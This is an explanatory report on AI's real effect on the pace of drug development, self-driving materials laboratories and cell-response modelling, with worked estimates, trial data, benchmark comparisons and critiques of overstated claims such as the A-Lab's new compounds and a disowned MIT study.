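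If fewer projects failed, patients with a disease that has no good treatment would get one sooner, even though each project would take just as long. Suppose companies start one project a year that will reach trials, and each takes ten years and has the same independent chance of success. The average wait for the first approved drug is then ten years plus one year for each failed project started before the first successful one.

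| Change | Drugs entering trials per approval | Length of one project | Average wait for the first approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 10 years | 19.4 years |
| Rentosertib's saving in discovery | 10.4 | 7.5–9 years | 16.9–18.4 years |
| No time at all before trials | 10.4 | 5–6.5 years | 14.4–15.9 years |
| A fifth fewer phase 2 failures | 7.2 | 10 years | 16.2 years |
| Half as many phase 2 failures | 4.9 | 10 years | 13.9 years |

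In this example, cutting phase 2 failures by a fifth helps more than everything AI saved on rentosertib's discovery, and halving them helps more than instant discovery. The calculation assumes the extra drugs passing phase 2 do as well in phase 3 as the others. It also assumes projects fail independently, which is too optimistic if many companies pursue the same mistaken idea.

### The record so far

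AI-discovered drugs have so far done better than others in phase 1, but not clearly in phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 such drugs that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023. Nearly 90% of those that completed phase 1 succeeded, compared with 40–65% historically. In phase 2 about 40% succeeded, which is normal for the industry, according to the analysis.

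Few of the drugs had finished phase 2, so the 40% is very uncertain. For example, if four out of ten drugs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. Whether 40% is an improvement also depends on the baseline. It is higher than the 30.7% from the 2006–2015 analysis, but the two figures come from different sets of drugs.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that the gap between the phases arises because AI designs molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet help to predict whether blocking a target will treat a disease. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 also tests the choice of target. Bender and colleagues are sceptical even about the phase 1 results, noting that most AI programmes work with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Comparing AI-designed drugs with conventional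 ones against the same targets would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

If 85% of AI-discovered drugs do pass phase 1 instead of 40–65%, and phase 2 success rates stay the same, between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many would reach phase 3. But *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* gives the example of DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after phase 1 despite a good safety profile. Companies drop drugs for commercial as well as medical reasons, so a discontinued drug does not always mean that the AI designed a bad molecule.

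Nobody has an authoritative count of AI-discovered drugs now in trials. The *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker*, a news aggregator, lists more than 173 programmes in early 2026, including about 94 in phase 1, 56 in phase 2 and 15 in phase 3. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, warns that publishers of such totals use their own definitions of an AI-designed drug. It also cites an analysis in which only 8 drugs, or 6.8%, had completed phase 2.

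### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, though many people would not call it AI-discovered. It is a pill from the Japanese company Takeda for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Takeda ran a trial comparing it directly with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. Stein Gold, who led the trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that after 16 weeks 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

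The argument over the label is about how zasocitinib was developed. IntuitionLabs traces the molecule to work that the companies Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016. They used free energy perturbation, a method that simulates the physical forces between atoms to calculate how a small change to a molecule affects its binding. A machine-learning model, by contrast, learns such patterns from examples. Other researchers had already shown that TYK2 was a good target. Zasocitinib therefore counts under a broad definition that includes any drug designed with heavy use of computers, but not under a narrow one that requires AI to have found the target or generated the molecule.

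HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that the FDA accepted Takeda's application for zasocitinib under priority review, based on phase 3 trials in nearly 3,000 people. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects a decision in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves it then, zasocitinib will have taken about eleven years, despite computer-aided design and a known target. The review accounts for only about six months of that, far less than the trials regulators require beforehand, so even an instant decision would shorten the whole path by about 5%.

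As of early December 2026, the FDA had not yet decided whether to approve zasocitinib, and no drug that meets the narrow definition had received approval. Scientific Computing World also reports that no AI-discovered drug has completed clinical trials and reached patients.

### Whether more candidates mean more medicines

AI is making it cheaper to find molecules that could become drugs, but some people in the industry doubt that this will lead to many more medicines. Santoro (2026) argues in ProMarket that finding molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine. In *Uneven Frontiers*, Formation Bio expects promising molecules to become abundant while clinical trials still limit how many become medicines. The company has built its strategy around that view, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

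The numbers partly support the doubters. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules known to affect biological targets, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A molecule that binds its target must also reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough, avoid serious harm and help the patient. If companies can afford only ten trials, doubling the number of candidate molecules produces no extra medicines unless the companies also get better at choosing among them.

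More candidates would help if somebody paid for more trials. In the example above, starting two projects a year instead of one would cut the average wait for the first approval from 19.4 years to 14.7, about as much as making discovery instantaneous. But companies would need twice the money and twice as many willing patients. New projects would also have to test different ideas. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, found that a quarter of drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Over the previous decade, the pipeline had nearly doubled, while the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply. Koller, quoted by Shaywitz, says the resulting molecules are aimed at the wrong targets.

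*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from Century of Bio, is more hopeful. Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) is the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending. The author, who invests in young biotechnology companies, agrees that the rising cost of trials is the main cause, but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines. Zasocitinib is some evidence that AI can produce much better medicines, even against a known target. It acts on the same target as an approved drug but cleared the skin of 2.6 times as many patients.

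Better molecules could also prevent some phase 2 failures. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* attributes 50–60% of them to drugs that did not work and another 30% to unacceptable safety problems. If better design turned every safety failure into a success, the phase 2 success rate would rise from about 31% to 51%. That is an upper limit, because some of those drugs would not have worked. Preventing the failures of drugs that did not work mostly requires better knowledge of the disease, although some fail despite a sound idea because too little of the drug reaches the right tissue.

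### Targets, patients and trials

AI could improve the choice of targets, as Insilico hopes it did with TNIK. Shaywitz agrees that strong evidence that a target drives a disease substantially improves a drug's chances. That evidence is hard to get. AlphaFold could learn from decades of measured protein structures, but a company often finds out whether a target matters in people only at the end of a trial. Koller proposes measuring much more human biology, particularly how it responds when researchers disturb it, and using AI to build models of specific diseases from the results.

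Choosing the right patients could make trials smaller, even for today's drugs. Suppose a drug helps only a third of the people who have a disease. The average benefit across all of them is then a third of the benefit to those who respond. Because the number of participants a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, a trial that includes everyone needs about nine times as many people as a trial of responders alone. If a model could identify the people who will respond, a trial of 100 could replace one of 900. Somebody would first have to show that the model's selection works, and the regulator would probably approve the drug only for the people it selects.

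For rentosertib, recruiting patients faster could save about as much time as AI saved in discovery. At the phase 2a pace, enrolling 320 patients in phase 3 would take 19 months, and treating the last patient would take another 12. If Insilico could enrol all the patients at once, the trial would take 12 months instead of 31, making it 2.6 times as fast. Instant recruitment is impossible for an uncommon disease, but Shaywitz expects AI to help find patients, select trial sites, draft regulatory documents and manage data. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* is less optimistic and, like Blekhman, attributes delays more to slow institutions than to a lack of intelligence.

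Shortening the 52 weeks of treatment is harder, because more computing doesn't make a disease progress faster. The main hope is to find an earlier sign that a drug is working. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell during treatment, and patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung capacity. If such a marker reliably predicted the one-year result, a company could drop a failing drug within weeks or run shorter trials.

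But a correlation over 12 weeks in 71 patients is far from enough to establish a marker. Researchers need to follow many patients until they know both the early signal and the eventual outcome, preferably for several drugs. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at the drug company Merck, recalls that a company needed a lot of evidence before it would stop a project because of one. Regulators ask for even more before they accept a marker as the main result of a trial. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for this work, because competitors can use a proven marker too. Shaywitz therefore suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies share the cost.

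## Materials: laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

Materials research does not need clinical trials, the slowest step in drug development, but unlike software development, it still needs physical experiments. A robot can often make and measure a sample of a new alloy or catalyst within hours. Self-driving laboratories speed up this work by using software to choose each experiment and robots to carry it out.

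In these laboratories, software proposes a recipe, such as a mixture of metals and a baking temperature. Robots make the sample, and instruments measure the property the researchers care about. The software then adds the result to its data and proposes another recipe.

### How the software picks the next experiment

Most self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. After a few initial experiments, often random ones, the software fits a statistical model that gives two numbers for every untried recipe: a predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule is then to choose the recipe with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero:

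expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ its uncertainty (the standard deviation) and b the best result so far. Φ(z) is the chance of beating b, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

Suppose a laboratory wants the baking temperature that makes a ceramic strongest. Its best sample so far, baked at 800°C, broke under 100 kg. The model's predictions for three other temperatures might look like this:

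| Temperature | Predicted strength | Uncertainty | Chance of beating 100 kg | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600°C | 60 kg | 20 kg | 2% | 0.2 kg |
| 810°C | 102 kg | 3 kg | 75% | 2.5 kg |
| 950°C | 90 kg | 20 kg | 31% | 4.0 kg |

The software tries 950°C, even though it predicts a weaker sample there, because the gain in strength could be large. If that sample breaks under 80 kg, the model assigns a higher probability that temperatures near 950°C produce weak samples, and 810°C is the better choice for the next round.

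### How many experiments this saves

Researchers commonly measure the benefit in two ways. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs. If random search takes 60 experiments and Bayesian optimisation takes 10, the factor is 6. The enhancement factor is the tested method's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. If the best catalyst after 20 experiments has an activity of 12 with the tested method and 10 with the reference method, the factor is 1.2.

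*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 33 acceleration factors from the literature, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Only seven come from studies that ran real experiments with both the method being tested and the one it was compared with. The rest come from simulations or from replaying old data. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for better metal films, which took 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random samples.

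The factor tends to rise with the number of variables. With ten possible settings for each variable, one variable gives ten recipes to try and four give 10,000, so trying every recipe soon becomes impractical. The relationship is loose, though, partly because the studies use different reference methods. Most use random search, which few researchers would choose. Only one of the 33 factors comes from a direct comparison of Bayesian optimisation with people. It is 1.3, from a simulated task with one variable, where experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten.

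People probably fall further behind when there are more variables. In another study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists did better for the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did.

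A more demanding target can also make the same optimiser look much better. Random search needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, and about 693 for the top 0.1%. One study of impact-resistant structures reported a speedup factor of 18 for matching the best result of a grid search, and 56 for matching the optimiser's own best result.

Enhancement factors are even harder to compare, because researchers use the term for two measures. Factors that compare the best property value each method found are between 1 and 2, while those that compare how many top performers each method found go as high as 23. If the best possible material is only 1.2 times as good as the median one, no search method can score above 1.2 on the first measure. The advantage usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrinks as random search catches up.

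### Why fewer experiments may not save time

Suppose a battery test takes a month. A laboratory with enough equipment can test 60 random recipes at once and finish in a month. An optimiser that needs only ten tests, but waits for each result before choosing the next recipe, takes ten months. Its acceleration factor is 6 because it needs a sixth as many tests, and it saves the cost of 50 batteries, but it takes ten times as long. Researchers can compromise by testing recipes in batches, although the software then has fewer results to use when choosing each recipe.

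Faster equipment can also save time without reducing the number of experiments. AIChE's *Speeding Up "Self-Driving" Labs* (2025) describes a design from North Carolina State University that collects ten times as much data as older self-driving laboratories and explores new materials at least three times as quickly. Measurements of speed or of experiments saved usually leave out the time spent building the laboratory. Adesiji and colleagues note that published comparisons also often leave out the earlier experiments researchers used to choose which range of recipes to search.

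### The search for a CO2 catalyst

Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The convergent laboratory*, report that a self-driving laboratory cut the search for a catalyst from an estimated 60 weeks to 5. The catalyst uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. In the main text of the original paper, *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) estimate that a conventional search would have taken about 34 weeks, which makes the speed-up about sevenfold instead of twelvefold.

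Kim and colleagues simulated the conventional search rather than running it. They fitted a model to their own measurements and used it in place of the laboratory. The simulated team tested 12 catalysts a week, in batches of six chosen by Bayesian optimisation, and needed about 410 catalysts to find one above a set level of activity. A team that tested only seven a week would need about 58 weeks, so a slower baseline might explain the figure of 60. Huerta and colleagues do not say how they got that figure, although one of their co-authors, Edward Sargent, is also a senior author of the catalyst study.

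The 5 weeks may also understate the length of the search, because they may cover only the rounds guided by the model. The team found the catalyst in the fifth round of 30 recipes, but had already tested 120 recipes to train the model (15 metals on their own and every pair of them in equal parts).

The robots worked quickly at some steps but not others. For a round of 30 catalysts, synthesis took about 15 hours, drying 12 and preparing the inks 2. The laboratory tested all 30 at three levels of current in about 2 hours. This produced 90 gas samples, which took another 21 hours to analyse at 14 minutes each. These steps add up to about 52 hours, so testing the catalysts faster would hardly reduce the total.

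People contributed a lot to the search. They chose the 15 metals, and after each round they corrected the model that predicted which recipes would work. The model added up separate curves, one for each chemical feature, so chemists could see how each feature affected the prediction and redraw any curve that looked wrong. The first round of data suggested that propylene forms by two different chemical routes, so the team edited the curves to favour metals suited to either. In the fourth round, the corrected model identified all ten high performers with only two false alarms. By the fifth, the corrections no longer improved the predictions, because the model had enough data to do as well without them.

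Kim and colleagues also report a 165-fold acceleration, about 33-fold from the equipment and 5-fold from the human corrections. Northwestern University's *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026) describes the discovery process as about 165 times faster, but the figure is a composite score that also counts labour costs. If it measured time alone, the 34 weeks would have shrunk to a day and a half. The 5-fold part comes from the simulation, which may favour the human-guided search because Kim and colleagues fitted it to data from that search.

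The pace itself is plausible. *Accelerated exploration of heterogeneous CO₂ hydrogenation catalysts* describes another automated search, which in six weeks made and tested 144 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into methanol. That is 24 a week, twice the rate Kim and colleagues assume for manual work.

### Letting a language model choose

A language model can replace Bayesian optimisation in the cycle. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simple task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target's absorption of light at three wavelengths. Each method had 48 attempts at each of three targets.

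The language model, Claude Opus 5, received only unnamed inputs and outputs, so it could not use information about colour from its training. It could write and run code, and mostly fitted simple curves to the data. It never used Bayesian optimisation, although the software was available.

| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian | Mixtures needed, language model | Bayesian, after its 12 random mixtures | Language model, after its first 5 mixtures |
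|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | No match in 36 | 6 |

The language model outperformed the Bayesian method on all three targets, but most of its lead on the first two came from how it started. It tried an equal mixture and then each liquid on its own, while the Bayesian method began with 12 random mixtures. If these opening samples are not counted, the gap falls from 11 mixtures to 4. A better opening might have helped the Bayesian method as much as a better way of choosing later mixtures. Qin and colleagues also ran each method only once per target, so luck could explain some of the difference.

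The robot spent about 4.5 minutes on each mixture, while either method took only 16 to 19 seconds to choose one. Needing 11 fewer mixtures therefore saved about 50 minutes. Avoiding 11 experiments would matter far more in a laboratory where each one takes a day.

The test also shows how a score can mislead. For the second target, the two methods produced visibly different colours that both matched the target at the three wavelengths. Once the language model had attributed the remaining error to measurement noise, it kept testing nearly identical mixtures to get a better reading by chance. A laboratory that reports only its best measurement would count such a reading as progress.

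### How often the robots need help

Qin and colleagues' robot needed no manual help in six runs of about four hours each. That is encouraging, but about 24 hours without a failure is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one every eight hours. The task also put little strain on the equipment, since the robot only had to move liquids and a plate. Two of the paper's co-authors founded the company that makes the robot.

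*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop the work overnight. The system alerts a graduate student, who looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

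Sisson does not report how often such stoppages happen, and laboratories seldom publish repair rates. Most robots in self-driving laboratories cannot detect and correct their own errors as they work, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), which presents a camera system that could help. Claims about speed, such as the A-Lab's reported pace of about 100 times that of a human researcher, are hard to judge without repair rates, because a laboratory that is very fast while it runs may still lose many nights to spills.

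### The A-Lab's new materials

In 2023, the A-Lab's team announced in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The targets came from databases of materials that calculations predict to be stable. Software identified each product by X-ray diffraction, which uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The main problem was disorder. A calculation may place two metals in a regular pattern, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, but in a real crystal they can be mixed at random. The ordered and disordered crystals scatter X-rays almost identically, except that the ordered one produces a few extra lines. Leeman and colleagues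 found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. Most of the others had also appeared in earlier literature.

The A-Lab's researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in 2026 with an *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, then checked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), the corrected count still includes partly disordered versions of the targets.

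The correction supports the claim that robots can make a wide range of compounds with little help, but not the claim that they discovered dozens of new ones. Making the samples took 17 days, but correcting the record took more than two years. More robots would not have sped up the correction, because the remaining work was carefully interpreting X-ray patterns and searching old papers.

Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test on 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together, baked some of the samples at 1,000°C for a week, and counted a success only if the predicted, ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 passed. Ten formed disordered versions, and many of the rest separated into mixtures of other substances. Although the researchers were looking out for known compounds, they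 learned only afterwards that earlier papers had described three of the compounds they made.

Choosing targets carefully can lead to a much higher success rate. In an earlier study that Di Gianluca and colleagues cite, chemists kept to one well-understood family of compounds, and 15 of the 16 they attempted formed as predicted. In another study, none of the 15 attempted did. A simple filter might also help. A published model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone gave 20% or less for all three of the new compounds, and more than 50% for most of the ten that came out disordered.

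Unless laboratories choose better which predicted materials to make, more predictions mostly add to the backlog. *From prediction to realization* describes millions of structures that AI has identified as stable, of which researchers had made only several hundred. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) finds that automated synthesis has not changed the overall rate of discovery much. Sceptics also doubt the value of many of the predictions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a critique of GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for predicting materials, which found little evidence that its candidates were simultaneously new, credible and useful.

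### The study MIT disowned

For a few months, there seemed to be good evidence that AI had also helped a company develop more materials and products. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* recounts that two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work in the press.

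Acemoglu and Autor later became concerned about the research and alerted MIT. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the findings. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and its author is no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor advised people not to rely on the findings in any discussion of AI and science.

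The figures were persuasive partly because they matched what many people expected. The gain shrank from 44% for materials to 17% for products, as it would if later steps limited the benefit from earlier ones. That may well happen in real companies, but this paper is not evidence for it. The paper was the best-known attempt to follow an AI tool from the laboratory to finished products across a whole company. The other studies described here cover single searches or comparisons between algorithms, so they cannot show how many more products a company would sell.

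### From a sample to a product

The CO2 catalyst shows how much work remains after a successful search. The robots made milligrams of it and tested it on one square centimetre. To test it at a larger scale, Kim and colleagues made 20 grams by hand, 1,500 times the original amount, and ran it in a cell of 25 square centimetres. A commercial plant would need far larger cells, with an even coating of catalyst and steady flows of gas and liquid.

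After 30 hours of operation, the catalyst's particles had begun to clump together. Kim and colleagues give more than 500 hours of continuous operation as the target for practical use. A single test of that length takes three weeks, longer than the machine time for all five rounds of the search. Laboratories can test many samples at once. They can also use harsher conditions to wear samples out sooner, but then they have to show that the faster test predicts normal wear.

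Cost is another obstacle. Although the catalyst outperformed earlier ones under similar conditions, only about 2% of the electric current went into making propylene. A factory would also have to pay for the other 98% and separate the propylene from the other products. Expensive ingredients can also rule out a material. In all three of the new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, at least half the atoms are platinum.

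By Amdahl's law, these later steps limit how much a faster search can speed up the whole project. If durability tests, scale-up and building a factory took five years, for example, cutting the search from 34 weeks to 5 would make the project about 1.1 times as fast. Cutting the search from 60 weeks to 5 would make the project about 1.2 times as fast.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a company selling a material that an AI research system found. Huerta and colleagues, two of whom work at Lila Sciences, report that the company's AI agents have found better catalysts for producing hydrogen, but they describe the catalysts' role in clean energy as still to come. Companies may not disclose how they found a material, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none exist.

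A search can save more time if it rejects impractical materials early. In a companion study to the CO2 work, Sargent's group looked for catalysts for splitting water, estimating each candidate's durability and whether it could be made, as well as its activity. After 379 experiments, the group had found seven ruthenium-based oxides that combined activity and durability better than the previous leading materials.

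## Cell biology: building models from scarce data

A model of a living cell has to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, across thousands of genes and many kinds of cell, whereas a materials laboratory can succeed by finding one good catalyst. With a good cell model, researchers could skip many experiments, for example by computing which gene to switch off to stop a tumour cell from dividing. How fast AI can improve such a model depends largely on how fast biologists can produce the data to train it.

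### AlphaFold and the data behind it

AlphaFold shows how well AI can do when the data already exist. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. The public AlphaFold database now covers more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and ions.

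Google DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited their measurements since 1971. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 per structure, those measurements cost about $17 billion. They were also unusually good training data, because they came in a standard format and a given protein usually folds the same way whoever measures it. The field also had a regular blind test in a competition called CASP, whose organisers have asked teams every two years since 1994 to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold took a few years to develop, but it relied on data collected over about five decades.

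AlphaFold sped up many tasks that depend on a protein's shape. Researchers can look up a predicted structure in seconds, whereas measuring one might take months or years, and they use the predictions to help interpret new X-ray data. AI research systems also use AlphaFold. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents that play a lead investigator and specialist scientists. The team used AlphaFold as one of its tools for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

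But a protein's shape does not show how much of the protein a cell makes, or what happens to the cell when a drug blocks it. Insilico already knew the shape of the pocket it wanted rentosertib to block, but still needed years of laboratory work and trials to learn whether blocking it helps patients.

### Predicting how a cell responds

To learn what a gene does, researchers often use the gene-editing method CRISPR to switch it off or make it more active in many cells. They then measure the response by counting the RNA copies that each cell has made from each of its genes, which gives up to about 20,000 readings per cell. A cell-response model takes the readings from unaltered cells and the name of the altered gene, and predicts the readings after the change. It is useful if it can do this for genes, combinations of genes or types of cell that nobody has tested.

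Several groups have built large neural networks, known as foundation models, for this task. They learn from millions of cells much as language models learn from text, by filling in readings that the training program has hidden. Their developers hoped the networks would learn how genes affect one another.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025, *Nature Methods*) compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with much simpler methods. One test used data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One of the simpler methods just added the effects of boosting each gene alone. If boosting gene A raises a third gene's measured activity by 2 and boosting gene B raises it by 1, the method predicts that boosting both will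 raise it by 3. Every neural network made larger errors than this, even though the method assumes that genes never interact.

In another test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was missing from their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a guess that the gene would have the average effect of all the tested genes. That guess does fairly well because cells respond to many changes in similar ways, such as growing more slowly. The study also found that a linear model improved only a little when given what foundation models had learned from ordinary cells, but improved more when given data on cells with altered genes. The far more plentiful measurements of ordinary cells are therefore a poor substitute for measurements of altered ones.

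Miller, Mejia and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the usual scores are badly calibrated, and that deep-learning models do beat such baselines on better-calibrated scores. For example, suppose that altering a gene changes 20 of 1,000 readings by 2 units each and does not affect the rest. A prediction of no change has an average squared error of 0.08. Another model correctly predicts which 20 readings will change, but puts the change at 1.5 units and is wrong by 0.3 on each of the other 980. Its error is 0.093, which is a worse score even though the model identified the genes a biologist is looking for. On those 20 genes alone, its error would be 0.25, compared with 4 for the prediction of no change.

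This is a good objection to the usual score, but scoring only the genes that changed ignores false alarms, where the model predicts a change that doesn't happen. These matter to a biologist relying on the model, who can't know before the experiment which genes will change. The best score depends on what the model is for. A good ranking is enough for choosing ten genes to test, but skipping the experiment requires the whole prediction to be right.

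More data may help more than better scores. The Tahoe-100M dataset, released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with nearly 400 drugs. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, used it with other data to train a model called State, which it reported outperformed earlier methods on large datasets. *AI for Biologists*, a review from November 2026, predicts that future models will have narrower uses than today's foundation models. It compares this to evolution, in which large early differences between species give way to finer adaptations to particular niches.

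### Why the data are slow to make

*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) notes that biomedicine has large experimental datasets in only a few areas, such as protein structures and single-cell measurements. Even in those areas, there are far more possible experiments than laboratories can run. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Measuring 100 cells for each pair would take 20 billion cells, 200 times as many as in Tahoe-100M, and would cover only one cell type under one set of conditions.

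Growth times limit how soon one experiment's results can inform the next. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, and a mouse takes about two months to mature. As with battery tests, a laboratory can run many samples at once, but it can't run rounds at the same time if each depends on the results of the last. If each round takes two weeks, the laboratory can complete only 26 of these rounds a year, even if an AI plans each one instantly.

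The measurements are also noisy. Counting a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare groups of cells rather than the same cell before and after a change. Halving the random error takes four times as many cells, and adding cells does not remove differences between laboratories or between batches made on different days. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, write that published papers often leave out negative results and experimental details, so a model trained on the literature learns mostly from experiments that worked.

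Even a perfect model of cells in a dish could be wrong about a patient. Many experiments use cancer cells that have grown in laboratories for decades, without the blood supply, immune system and neighbouring tissues they would have in a body. Clinical trials are the final test, but few of the altered genes or molecules that laboratories study ever lead to one, so cell models have far more data from laboratory-grown cells than from people.

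Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that even a finished experiment may give only part of the answer. If a drug fails to kill tumour cells, for example, the target may be wrong, or too little of the drug may have entered the cells.

### Adam, Eve and the yeast laboratory

One way to get more data is to automate experiments. Ross King, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and the University of Cambridge, has worked on this for more than two decades. His first robot scientist, Adam, studied what the genes of baker's yeast do. It wrote competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. By 2009 Adam had made new discoveries, and King describes it as the first machine to do so by repeating this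 cycle. A second robot, Eve, followed in 2015 and searched for early drug candidates. King regards it as the forerunner of today's self-driving laboratories.

In 2026, King's group published a new system, again for yeast. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it works:

1. The system searches a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of mutant strains that all cope badly with lithium.
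2. It links the patterns to an older dataset of amino acid levels in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. If strains that cope badly with lithium also tend to have little arginine, it proposes that extra arginine will help yeast survive lithium.
3. For each amino acid, it picks the hypothesis with the strongest statistical link, along with a different amino acid to use as a control.
4. Language-model agents design the experiment and turn it into instructions for the robots.
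5. The robots grow yeast with and without the harmful substance, adding none, a little or a lot of the amino acid. Instruments record growth over time and measure the chemicals inside the cells at the end.
6. Software analyses the results and stores them, including the failures, in a database that later hypotheses can draw on.

The system generated 1,933 hypotheses, and Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine, including a follow-up.

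| Prediction | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | As predicted |
| Glutamate makes spermine more harmful | As predicted |
| Glutamate makes formic acid more harmful | Opposite |
| Glutamine makes acetic acid less harmful | Opposite |
| Lysine makes very high sugar levels more harmful | Opposite |
| Arginine makes lithium less harmful | Little or none |
| Proline makes lactic acid less harmful | Little or none |
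| Aminoadipate makes formic acid less harmful (follow-up) | As predicted |
| Proline makes formic acid more harmful (stored data) | Little or none |

In the six cases with a clear effect, the system predicted the direction correctly three times, the average expected from guessing. Six cases are too few to judge its accuracy, but they do not suggest that it already models yeast well. Each hypothesis also assumed that feeding yeast a substance would raise the level of that substance inside the cells. This assumption held for only one of the three correct predictions, the one about arginine and caffeine.

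A likely reason for the errors is that the system started from correlations between strains. A third problem may cause mutants both to cope badly with lithium and to have little arginine, in which case extra arginine does not help. The wrong predictions still led to useful findings, such as the protective effect of lysine at high sugar levels, which Brunnsåker and colleagues had not expected.

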